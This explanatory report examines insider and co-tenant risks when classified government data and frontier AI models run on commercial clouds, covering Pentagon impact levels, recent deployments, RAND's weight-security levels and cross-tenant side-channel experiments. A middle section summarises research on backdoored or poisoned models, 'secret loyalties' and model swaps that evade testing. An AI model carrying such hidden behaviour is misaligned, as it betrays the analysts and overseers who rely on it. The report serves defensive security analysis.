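# Insider and tenant risks when government secrets and frontier AI models share commercial clouds

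## How governments run secret work and AI models on commercial clouds

In cloud computing, customers rent computing power, storage and software from data centres they neither own nor run. The largest sellers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle. All four have sought work under the American military's joint cloud contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DISA approves Google to host more sensitive DOD cloud data*. Some of them also operate classified regions, which are sets of data centres, separate from the public ones, that hold only secret or top secret work. Since a 2024 deal, classified networks have also carried frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems built by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

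The same machines now hold the government's secrets and the AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The model's integrity also needs protection, meaning that the model in use is the one officials approved and nobody has secretly altered how it behaves. Cutting the machines off from the internet keeps most outside attackers away, but it does much less to stop insiders, people who misuse access they legitimately hold, whether they work for the government, the cloud company, a contractor or the model's developer. It also doesn't remove the other tenants, the customers whose workloads run on the same infrastructure. How much danger either group poses depends on what the government shares with the cloud company's other customers.

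### How a cloud is built

The bottom layer of a commercial cloud is hardware: servers, storage and the network that joins them. A single server often has more capacity than one customer needs, so the cloud company divides it. Software called the hypervisor splits the physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and stops each from reading the others' memory. A virtual machine looks like a private computer to the tenant who rents it, but another customer's virtual machine may be running on the same chip.

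The control plane sits above the individual machines and consists of the management systems that create, configure and grant access to everything else. A tenant who wants another machine, a bigger disk or a new user account sends a request to the control plane, which carries it out. Privileged operators patch the hypervisors, replace failed parts and investigate faults. They are people (or automated systems) at the cloud company or its contractors with administrative power over customers' machines.

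The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the Pentagon's cloud security rules, warns in its security requirements guide for cloud companies, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), that flaws in virtualisation software, outside interfaces and management systems could open hidden connections into customers' systems or give the provider's privileged users access to customers' data. DISA says that good configuration removes many of these threats and that the remaining risk "may or may not be acceptable."

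DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the companion volume for military customers, divides security duties according to what the customer rents. A customer renting bare infrastructure secures its own operating systems, applications and virtual network, while the cloud company secures the hypervisors, servers, storage and physical network. A customer renting a finished application secures little more than its data, its user accounts and a few settings. In both cases, the cloud company runs the hypervisor and employs the staff who maintain it.

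A cloud service may also involve more than one company. In an example from DISA, company A's application runs on company B's infrastructure in company C's data centre. All three companies, each with its own employees, fall under the rules, and company A is contractually responsible for the other two.

Military systems at every level must be able to encrypt the data they store with keys that only the military customer controls. According to DISA, customer-held keys limit the insider threat from the provider's personnel by increasing the work they would need to do. This protection applies to stored data. Programs, including AI models answering questions, ordinarily need data decrypted in the machine's memory while they work on it.

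### How a model is served from a cloud

After training a model, the developer delivers its weights as a set of very large files. The cloud company, or whoever runs the service, loads the weights into the memory of servers fitted with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Software takes in a user's text, called the prompt, runs it through the weights and returns the result. One loaded copy can serve many users, one request after another or several at once. While a request is running, the prompt, the weights and the partial answer are in the memory of machines that the cloud company maintains.

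A commercial model can be useful to the government without having government documents in its weights. As German explained in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026), secure systems for government mostly rely on retrieval-augmented generation. An analyst types a question, such as how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a private library that holds only documents the analyst has clearance to see, then passes the relevant passages to a commercial model on secure servers, which uses them to draft an answer. Operators often set the system to erase the question and answer when the session ends, so that the model doesn't keep the exchange or learn from it.

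The alternative is to train a model on the secret files themselves. That would weaken compartmentalisation, the practice of letting each analyst see only what the job requires, because anyone able to question the model might extract secrets it learned in training. German notes that a report of Pentagon discussions about such training drew immediate criticism. Training on secret files would also make the weights more valuable to a thief, since a copy of the model would contain some of the secrets.

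Retrieval keeps the documents separate from the model, but it involves more parties. In the arrangement that first put Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks, Anthropic built the model, while the data-analysis contractor Palantir and AWS operated the software platforms and cloud services that hosted it. The military supplied the users and the secrets, so an insider could come from any of the four organizations.

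### The Impact Levels

The Pentagon grades clouds by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Its Impact Levels (IL), numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, build on FedRAMP, the American scheme for approving clouds for unclassified federal use. The levels also govern who may share infrastructure, which matters more for tenant risk than data sensitivity does. The table is based on the January 2025 edition of DISA's guide for cloud companies.

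| Level | Data | Permitted tenants |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data and other unclassified data that needs little protection | Anyone, the general public included |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect | Federal, state, local and tribal governments, companies that support them, and sometimes other companies |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information needing more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors running systems for them |
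| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies and cleared contractors, on infrastructure dedicated to such work |

DISA's rules on separation at IL5 are not quite consistent. Its general discussion accepts logical separation (by software) from outside customers' unclassified clouds at IL2, IL4 and IL5, "and not necessarily physical separation." Its rules specific to IL5, however, require physical separation from every tenant outside the federal government. DISA notes that it is reviewing this passage. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* shows one way a company reaches this level, which is to require customers to use Assured Workloads, a set of controls that Google supplies within its cloud. So it would be unwise to assume from the IL5 label alone that a workload has hardware to itself.

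The Pentagon has used the term "IL7" in public announcements since May 2026, but neither of DISA's January 2025 guides defines it, so outsiders cannot look up what it requires of a cloud company as they can for IL6. For anything above Secret, DISA refers customers to cloud services that the intelligence agencies offer, and its guide for military customers excludes such missions from its scope. Journalists differ on what IL7 means. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* says it means environments for top secret and other critical information, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says they are for "highly restricted data". Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with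 AI giants, but not Anthropic*, puts the ceiling of both IL6 and IL7 at Secret. That last reading is probably wrong, because IL7 would then add nothing to IL6, but the guides contain no definition to refute it.

### Three meanings of sharing

People say that a government "shares" a commercial cloud, and they may mean any of three things.

Two tenants on a commercial cloud may share a physical server, with the hypervisor keeping them apart. DISA addresses this case by requiring IL4 providers to prevent or mitigate the risk that one customer reaches another's data through the shared hardware.

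Sharing a cloud may mean sharing a region, where tenants have separate servers but share buildings, a network, a control plane and operators. An intruder could not use a hypervisor fault to move from one tenant to the other in this arrangement, but might be able to use a stolen administrator account. The shared buildings matter less. DISA's separation rules cover the hardware, the network and the management systems, and consider physical space only at IL6.

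Or they may mean a shared company. In that case, the government has its own servers in its own guarded buildings, under its own control plane, but still depends on the code, staff and suppliers behind the company's public cloud. A hypervisor flaw in the commercial product is very likely to be in the secret one too.

A classified region removes some of this by excluding the general public and ordinary corporate customers from both the servers and the control plane. DISA's rules require an IL6 cloud to run on dedicated infrastructure, in facilities approved for classified work, as a closed environment with its own processing, storage and management planes. Users reach it through SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network, or other approved circuits. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) explains why a government cannot just rent part of an ordinary region. Commercial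 AI clouds are huge shared regions that customers reach over the open internet, and classified work needs cleared buildings, cleared staff and no connection to the public internet.

Tenants at IL6 still share machines, though with a smaller set of neighbours. DISA considers virtual separation sufficient between federal tenants at this level, and between their secret missions. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* repeats the rule for the company's own customers. Two agencies, or two programmes within one agency, may therefore have only the hypervisor between them on a server, and the lists of people entitled to know their secrets may be quite different. A contractor running a Secret system for the military can also be on the same cloud. Everyone there has passed some form of vetting, which is a real barrier to an outside spy but a much weaker one to an insider.

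A classified cloud still relies on almost all of the company that runs the commercial one. DISA expects the infrastructure of an IL6 cloud to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering. Microsoft says Azure Government Secret, its classified cloud, has the same principles and architecture as commercial Azure, and AWS holds its classified regions to the same standards of reliability and durability as its others. Copying the commercial product gives the government a system that a very large number of customers have used, and that has been repaired, over many years, which a government-only design would not offer. But the company's commercial engineers presumably wrote most of the code that a classified region runs, and someone must keep bringing in new versions for the copy to stay close. Those versions can carry in mistakes or code that someone has planted.

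Microsoft says cleared US citizens operate Azure Government Secret. DISA restricts administrators at IL4 and above to US citizens, nationals or "U.S. persons," a legal category that also includes permanent residents. Its requirements also cover subcontractors, including maintenance firms whose work could affect security. These rules govern the people who run and service the region, but have less control over the people who wrote its software or made its chips.

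| What is in common | Ordinary commercial region | Classified region at IL6 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Possibly any customer of the cloud company | Other federal tenants and cleared contractors |
| Region: network, control plane, operators | All customers of the region | Only the classified tenants; the management plane is closed |
| Company: code, staff, suppliers | All customers of the company | Code and design largely the same; vetted operators |

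This distinction affects which evidence applies to a classified region. An experiment in which one tenant spies on another through a shared chip is relevant only if the attacker could be another cleared tenant in that region. A break-in at a public cloud's control plane does not by itself give access to a secret cloud, but a compromise of the company's source code or of a supplier could affect both.

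### The deployment record

Claude came first, through a 2024 arrangement with Palantir and AWS. German describes it as one of the only large language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026. The military used it there through Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence and targeting work. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. DefenseScoop reported that only Anthropic, of those four, had models in classified workflows at that point.

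The mass deployment was on unclassified systems. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chat platform at IL5 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. Over 1.3 million people had used it by 1 May 2026, and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on 31 August, also at IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude had also been on the list, but was taken off after Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides went to court.

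That quarrel also sped up the search for other models to run on the secret networks. xAI and OpenAI reached agreements in February 2026. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published on 1 May by the War Department (the current administration's name for the Defense Department), announced deals with eight companies to deploy their technology at IL6 and IL7: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Oracle joined some hours after the others, so a few reports count seven. The eight are an odd mix, since OpenAI builds models, Nvidia is best known for chips, Oracle runs clouds, and Google does both models and clouds. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not yet publicly released a model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary that July.

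How much of this was operating on 1 May is unclear. Breaking Defense reported that the eight companies' systems were "now approved" for IL6 and IL7, but its article gave no availability dates, and a Pentagon spokesperson told its reporter that some companies were still finalising contract details. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies had full authorisation and which were on a fast track to it, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

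The approval process supports the cautious reading. DISA first authorises a cloud offering provisionally, and then an official responsible for each military system accepts the risk of using it. A company new to this level cannot obtain its IL6 authorisation before it has a contract, because the government needs the contract to clear the company's facilities, so a signed agreement is closer to the start of the process than to the end. An application that runs on another company's authorised cloud still needs its own authorisation. Microsoft and AWS already ran authorised Secret clouds, but their authorisation covered the cloud services and would not automatically extend to a model loaded onto them.

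The contracts might have settled some of this. On 6 July, Warren asked the Pentagon for the full terms of its contracts with all eight companies and complained that officials had disclosed little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use."

AWS was expanding its classified clouds over the same months. It had announced a second Secret region, Secret-West, at its conference in late 2025, and on 30 June 2026 it launched AWS Secret Cloud for Industry (Konkel, *AWS launches Secret cloud for industry's classified workloads*, 2026). Defence contractors previously had to build and maintain their own computer rooms for classified programmes. They can now run classified work they own on AWS, and train or run AI models there. The arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman is the first to deploy. Amazon describes the service both as the same infrastructure that the Pentagon relies on and as a "physically and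 logically isolated environment" for the contractors. Both descriptions can be true if the design, code and operators are shared and the servers are separate, but Amazon does not specify in the announcement what is shared. Either way, more private companies now depend on a single provider's classified services.

On the same occasion, Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, through October 2030, for moving more of their work to its cloud. It also announced a Secret-level cloud with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The cloud is the first with agency-wide authorisation to process Secret/Restricted Data, the category for nuclear weapons information, and it is due to host AI work.

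Smaller providers want to follow. On 30 July CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the leading AI laboratories, announced that it would put its platform inside accredited secure facilities for American intelligence and defence agencies. Leidos, a large government contractor, would handle accreditation and security architecture. The Next Web found little behind the announcement so far, because the definitive agreements were unsigned and deployment depended on federal budgets. If the plan goes ahead, the agencies will use the same software stack that CoreWeave rents to commercial laboratories, rebuilt to meet classified rules. They would again share a provider with other customers, this time including the developers of frontier models.

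Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael added that Maven's users had taken to ChatGPT and found Grok faster. His remark describes use of models from two of the eight companies, whereas the May announcement described only agreements. There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon met its September deadline. The ban also had a reported exception, since the National Security Agency was said in May to be using Anthropic's Mythos model.

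At the end of 2026, the American military uses several frontier models on unclassified systems and at least two on classified ones, and its agreements suggest more will follow. Officials say this variety protects against dependence on one supplier, but it also makes the secret networks rely on more developers, code bases and staffs. Outsiders cannot tell from the public announcements which company's classified cloud region runs which developer's weights.

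Allied governments have moved in the same direction, though less is public. Australia announced in July 2024 that AWS would build a top secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies. According to Amazon, Britain's tax authority is spending over £450 million to move three older data centres to AWS, and hundreds of British government departments use the company's services, but Amazon's account doesn't cover classified work. When an ally puts secrets on an American company's cloud, sharing that company with other customers raises a further concern, because the code, and probably many of the people who maintain it, are in another country.

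## Threat models: who could attack what

A cleared contractor on the same server, a cloud engineer with administrator access and the company that trained the model are all close to a government's secrets, but they can reach different things and have different reasons to misuse them. Security specialists describe these differences in a threat model, which sets out what needs protecting, who might attack it, how each attacker could reach it and what defenses are in place.

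Building a threat model mostly means stating assumptions. Security specialists list the assets, sort the possible attackers by skill, money and existing access, and list the routes to each asset, called attack vectors. They then judge which attackers could manage which routes and choose defences to match. If they leave out an attacker, they will probably have no defence against that attacker, so a threat model built for one purpose can mislead people who use it for another. The best-known threat model for frontier AI concerns the theft of model weights, but a government also has to worry about its own data and about how the model behaves.

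### RAND's framework for theft

That threat model comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. They also searched published sources for real attacks. They listed an attack route if they found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

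The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories are common to any company's computer security: running unauthorised code, abusing people's credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten backup copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as querying a model enough times to train an imitation of it. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (including side channels), physical entry, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which means bribing, blackmailing or planting people.

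RAND then defined five levels of attacker capacity and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework two years later and kept the same definitions. The budgets below are for a single operation and exclude infrastructure the attacker already has.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Comparable resources | Some of the defences RAND adds |
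|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Approval by several people, restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme |
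| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

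RAND makes more cautious claims at higher security levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

RAND's framework doesn't cover insiders until SL3, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The SL3 insider is someone like a disgruntled employee, with good access but few resources. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the same employee and provides money, planning and technical help, the operation belongs at SL4 or SL5. Foreign services are the obvious enemy of a classified cloud, so meeting only SL3 would give it too little protection, even though that level's definition includes "insider threats".

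Compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the federal cloud accreditation scheme, is one of dozens of measures at SL4. A cloud with that accreditation could still lack others, such as confidential computing or hardware limits on outgoing data.

### What the experts' scores measure

RAND's experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. Each score is a rough judgement of how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed. The score combines the chance that the weakness exists, the attacker's ability to exploit it, and the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps must follow. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of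 mass" of opinion.

These scores don't measure how often attackers use each method. A method with a high score may rarely be used, and one with a low score may still succeed somewhere if enough attackers try it. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but that figure measures capacity, not actual attacks on AI companies.

The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they don't directly show how a classified region would fare. The experts agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and that insiders are a significant risk. They disagreed about the strongest attackers and about side channels, which one tenant might use to spy on another. On defences against states, some thought the SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder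 a top-priority operation.

RAND thought its estimates might be too low because the best attacks stay hidden for years. The estimates are also out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws without help. The estimates for the weakest attackers are probably the most outdated, since those attackers gain the most from AI that supplies the skills they lack.

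### Secrets are smaller than weights

Several of RAND's defences rely on the size of a frontier model's weights. The weights fill terabytes, so a defender can make copying them slow and conspicuous by capping the data that leaves a machine. Many experts also doubt that anyone could leak a whole set of weights through a side channel, although RAND notes that a side channel could leak the key that decrypts them. Size protects government data much less, because even a low-bandwidth channel could leak a password, an agent's name or a paragraph of a war plan.

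The 2026 extension is therefore a better guide to small secrets, although its subject is AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Some of these are short enough to leak in a conversation. The researchers drew on 20 experts to list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, most of them carried over from 2024. Six are specific to insights: surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from within, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing people out in conversation, former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks information it holds. The experts gave yes-or-no answers about whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted these to a five-point scale, so these scores are also opinions. The experts worried most about human intelligence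 operations.

Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which governments already practise. They warn that internal AI tools with broad access can undermine it by showing people information from compartments they have no right to see. An assistant that searches a classified library would do the same if its access checks failed, even without an attack on the cloud.

### Work towards the top level

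AI developers don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with a few starting on SL4. This personal estimate is now 18 months old. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which brings together developers, cloud and chip companies, and government specialists. The Task Force says on its Institute for Security and Technology page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice does not reach SL5.

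The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. It sets out what developers must start building now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would block theft of the weights even if every other defence failed, and at least two authorised people would have to be present in the secure zones at all times.

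The complete standard will build on IL6, the Pentagon's level for Secret data, which the drafters evidently think falls short of SL5. They also list problems they can't yet solve: private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host machine's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

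A government puts a model on a classified cloud so that people can query it, but the draft covers a developer's own research, training and internal use. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether anyone could still answer users' queries at SL5.

### Theft and alteration

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it uncorrupted) and availability (keeping systems running). Stealing a model breaches its confidentiality, while secretly changing how it behaves breaches its integrity. RAND limited its 2024 study to theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. It excluded poisoned training data, which it judged unlikely to help a thief, and considered manipulating a model only as a step towards stealing one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set almost the same limits in 2026.

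Some of RAND's defences against theft also protect against alteration. Limiting who can access the weights also limits who can change them. At SL3, RAND also recommends that several people approve sensitive actions and that staff frequently compare systems with a trusted baseline. But the measures most specific to theft focus on data leaving the facility, and a cap on outgoing data does not stop an operator from swapping one file for another inside it. The harm also differs, because nobody can recall a stolen copy, but a government can restore a clean model if it notices the change and has kept one.

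Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, study the alteration of models and find no framework for it comparable to RAND's. They separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests. Subversion may be a general political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions, or a backdoor, which can stay dormant through testing. In the most serious form, which they call a secret loyalty, the model pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger. They think current models are not capable of this but may be soon. One danger they describe is an intelligence analyst relying on a model that systematically underestimates an adversary.

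The likely attackers differ too. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to alter a model, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They leave out ordinary criminals, who could earn more by stealing the weights or holding data to ransom. These ratings are also judgements, not based on a count of incidents.

In a cloud, the threat to worry about is a model swap, Banerjee and Aarne's term for replacing the approved weights with a doctored set. They recommend requiring more than one person to approve each deployment and checking the running model at intervals, preferably through hardware, against the approved hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash is good evidence that the weights are the ones officials approved, but it can't show that the developer delivered a clean model. Experimenters have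 planted hidden behaviour during training, before any approved hash exists. The hash also doesn't cover the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, which an attacker could swap separately.

Others have begun to address this gap. Thiergart and colleagues make integrity an explicit aim of their SL5 draft and require developers to isolate and screen all outside data in case someone has poisoned it. They concede that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers. The research organisation MITRE has also drawn up SAFE-AI, a set of security controls for AI systems.

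### Four actors and three assets

RAND wrote its framework for the developer's security team, so it treats the developer as the victim. A government must also consider the developer a possible attacker, along with the cloud company, the other tenants and parts suppliers. The table applies this to a commercial model in a classified region at IL6. DISA or the security researchers recommend or require the barriers listed, but public documents rarely confirm which barriers a particular region has.

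| Actor | Government data | Model weights | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | No access, though it may run on the same server. Barrier: the hypervisor | No access to the files, but may query the same model. Barrier: the hypervisor and limits on queries | Can send prompts, which do not change the weights. Barrier: the hypervisor, and not training the model on users' exchanges |
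| Privileged operator | Administers machines that hold decrypted data. Barrier: customer-held keys for stored data; vetting, logs and perhaps confidential computing for data in use | Administers machines that hold the weights. Barrier: approval by several people, restricted interfaces, limits on outgoing data, perhaps confidential computing | May be able to replace the weights, the system prompt or the software that runs the model. Barrier: hash checks and approval by several people |
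| Model's developer | No access if the region is closed and none of its staff work there. Barrier: the closed network | Owns the originals, so no barrier applies | Full control before delivery; afterwards, whatever the update process allows. Barrier: the government's tests and its approval of updates |
| Component supplier | No access itself, but its chip or code handles the data. Barrier: checks on suppliers, and a closed network that gives stolen data no way out | No access itself, but its chip or code handles the weights. Barrier: signed software and limits on outgoing data | Could supply altered software, or sell the developer poisoned training data. Barrier: code signing and data screening |

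The privileged operator is the only actor whose ordinary job brings them close to all three assets. Experts told RAND's researchers about "break glass" access, the emergency or administrative rights that let a few people bypass the usual controls, and the researchers call it a particular concern. A developer has limited power to fix this from outside. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Readers of developers' safety policies have disagreed about whether "insiders" includes the cloud company's staff, which affects what the developer has promised to defend against.

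A framework built around theft covers little of the risk from the developer, which can't steal what it owns. The developer's power lies in the last column, where the main check on a new model is the government's own testing, which a dormant backdoor could pass. The developer also keeps copies of the weights outside the classified cloud. A thief who wants only the model would sensibly target the least protected copy, so a well-guarded classified region protects the weights less than it protects the government's data.

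Suppliers can attack without logging in, because their products are already inside the network. Defenders then rely heavily on the network being closed to keep stolen data from getting out. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests for accidental links to the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. This is one person's figure, but it suggests that operators can't assume a network will stay isolated after they build it.

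The rows can also overlap. A tenant who steals an operator's credentials has the operator's access, so RAND's SL3 controls on staff also help against outsiders posing as staff. Without stolen credentials, another tenant has the least access of the four. Researchers can also test the barrier between tenants in a laboratory, which they can't do with an operator's loyalty.

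## Laboratory experiments on leaks between tenants

A tenant can learn about a neighbour without breaking through the hypervisor, because the two run on the same chips. One tenant's work can slow the other's programs or leave data behind in a part of the processor that both use. Researchers have used these effects to recover a web server's secret key on Google's cloud, to work out which language model a neighbour was running, and to reconstruct prompts that others had sent to a model. The danger to a classified region depends mostly on how fast the data leaks and whether an attacker could get onto the right machine.

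### Why shared hardware leaks

Main memory is slower than the processor, so the chip keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store next to the processor's cores. A program can tell whether data was in the cache by timing the read. If two tenants share a cache, each one's activity changes the other's timings. Sharing almost anything else they have to queue for has the same effect, including the circuits that serve main memory and the driver software that runs a GPU.

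Timing usually reveals a neighbour's activity, such as when it is busy and perhaps which program it is running. Reading the contents of its memory is harder, but some processor flaws make it possible. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and runs those instructions early, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work may have used data that the program had no right to read, and it leaves traces in the cache. Transient execution attacks can use those traces to recover the data itself.

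A side channel leaks data from a victim who is unaware of it, while a covert channel requires a sender and a receiver who cooperate. The sender, who can already read the secret, deliberately produces a pattern that the receiver decodes elsewhere on the same machine. Covert channels tend to be faster and more reliable because the sender chooses the signal. However, they only carry secrets past a barrier, so the attacker first needs an insider or a planted program on the victim's side to obtain them. A covert channel could matter on a classified cloud, where a program in one compartment could pass material to an accomplice in another without using a network connection that guards can inspect. But the speed of a covert channel is a poor guide to how fast an attacker without inside help could read the same data.

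### Reading another virtual machine's memory

*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, reports the strongest result. The researchers rented virtual machines from Google Cloud and AWS, two of the largest commercial clouds, through ordinary customer accounts and tried to read the memory of other virtual machines on the same server. They had both companies' permission but no inside knowledge of their software. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, builds on L1TF, a flaw in older Intel processors that researchers discovered in January 2018 and that can expose whatever is in a processor core's cache. Replacing every old chip would have been expensive, so cloud companies changed their software to keep one tenant's data out of the cache while another tenant was using it. L1TF Reloaded defeated this protection by combining the flaw with a common pattern in hypervisor code that engineers had considered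 harmless.

On Google's machines, the researchers recovered a test web server's private key, which would let a thief impersonate the site, in 25 of 28 attempts. The successful attempts took 14.2 hours on average, but times varied widely because the opening step alone could take from half an hour to three days. When the researchers added virtual machines that kept the server's memory, disks and network extremely busy, all ten attempts succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average. They added this load because many engineers had assumed that the noise of a real cloud would drown out such faint signals.

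The attack did less damage on AWS. It revealed that other virtual machines existed and exposed some of the host's own data, but it could not read the contents of victims' machines because AWS keeps customers' memory out of the range that its hypervisor can address. In *L1TF Reloaded*, their report to the two companies, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) concluded that customer data was at direct risk on Google's cloud, while on AWS the flaw weakened security without directly endangering customers. They did not establish whether some customer data remained exposed elsewhere on AWS's hosts, and they urged Amazon to publish how its defence works.

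Google agreed that the attack threatened its customers. It paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given, and added a defence that normally keeps sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's reach. Both companies also patched the hypervisor code. The patch removes one instance of a very common pattern. That instance turned up even though Google had tried in 2020 to remove every one it could find, so there may well be others. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during months of testing, so a provider's statement that it has seen no such attacks is weak evidence that none have happened.

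VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, affects newer chips. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's Zen series and several generations of Intel processors among them. The attack lets a malicious virtual machine read the memory of QEMU, a host program that provides virtual machines with disks and other devices. That memory may contain disk encryption keys. SC Media reported a leak rate of 32 bytes per second with 98.7% accuracy, and a success rate of 43%. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* puts the total time at 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, while SC Media puts it at less than 13 minutes.

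The researchers demonstrated VMScape on AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, apparently outside any commercial cloud, so it is weaker evidence about real providers than L1TF Reloaded. Those providers may have added their own defences, as AWS had. VMScape works against KVM, the open-source hypervisor from which Google's and AWS's hypervisors derive. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2025) passed on an explanation that the rival hypervisor Xen is not vulnerable because it handles requests from virtual machines differently and so lacks the route that VMScape uses.

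The processor makers treated VMScape as a software problem. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) said existing protections could be used against it, and according to Ubuntu's security page, the vendors considered changes to the chips' built-in code unnecessary. Linux developers released a fix, but tenants depend on the cloud company to install it on its hosts.

### A page of text and a terabyte of weights

L1TF Reloaded leaked about one byte per second. At that rate, leaking a 500-word page of plain text (roughly 3,000 bytes) would take 50 minutes, and leaking a terabyte of model weights would take almost 32,000 years.

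These figures assume that every byte is read correctly and that the attacker already knows where to look. At that speed, about 95% of bytes were correct on AWS, but only half were on Google's machines, because of a defence that Google has not made public. On Google's machines, finding the web server's 256-byte key took almost 14 hours, and reading it then took about 24 minutes on average. At that reading pace, a page would take nearly five hours.

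A patient attacker could therefore plausibly collect a page of a report or a list of names this way, but not a frontier model. RAND warned that the key that decrypts a model's weights could also leak. The key is typically only 32 bytes long, so reading it at one byte per second would take about half a minute. A thief who obtained it would still need to copy the encrypted files another way.

### Leaks through shared and linked GPUs

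Some recent GPU experiments corrupted GPU memory, which might alter a model. The others revealed what a neighbouring tenant's GPU was doing, but none of them recovered the text of a prompt or any model weights.

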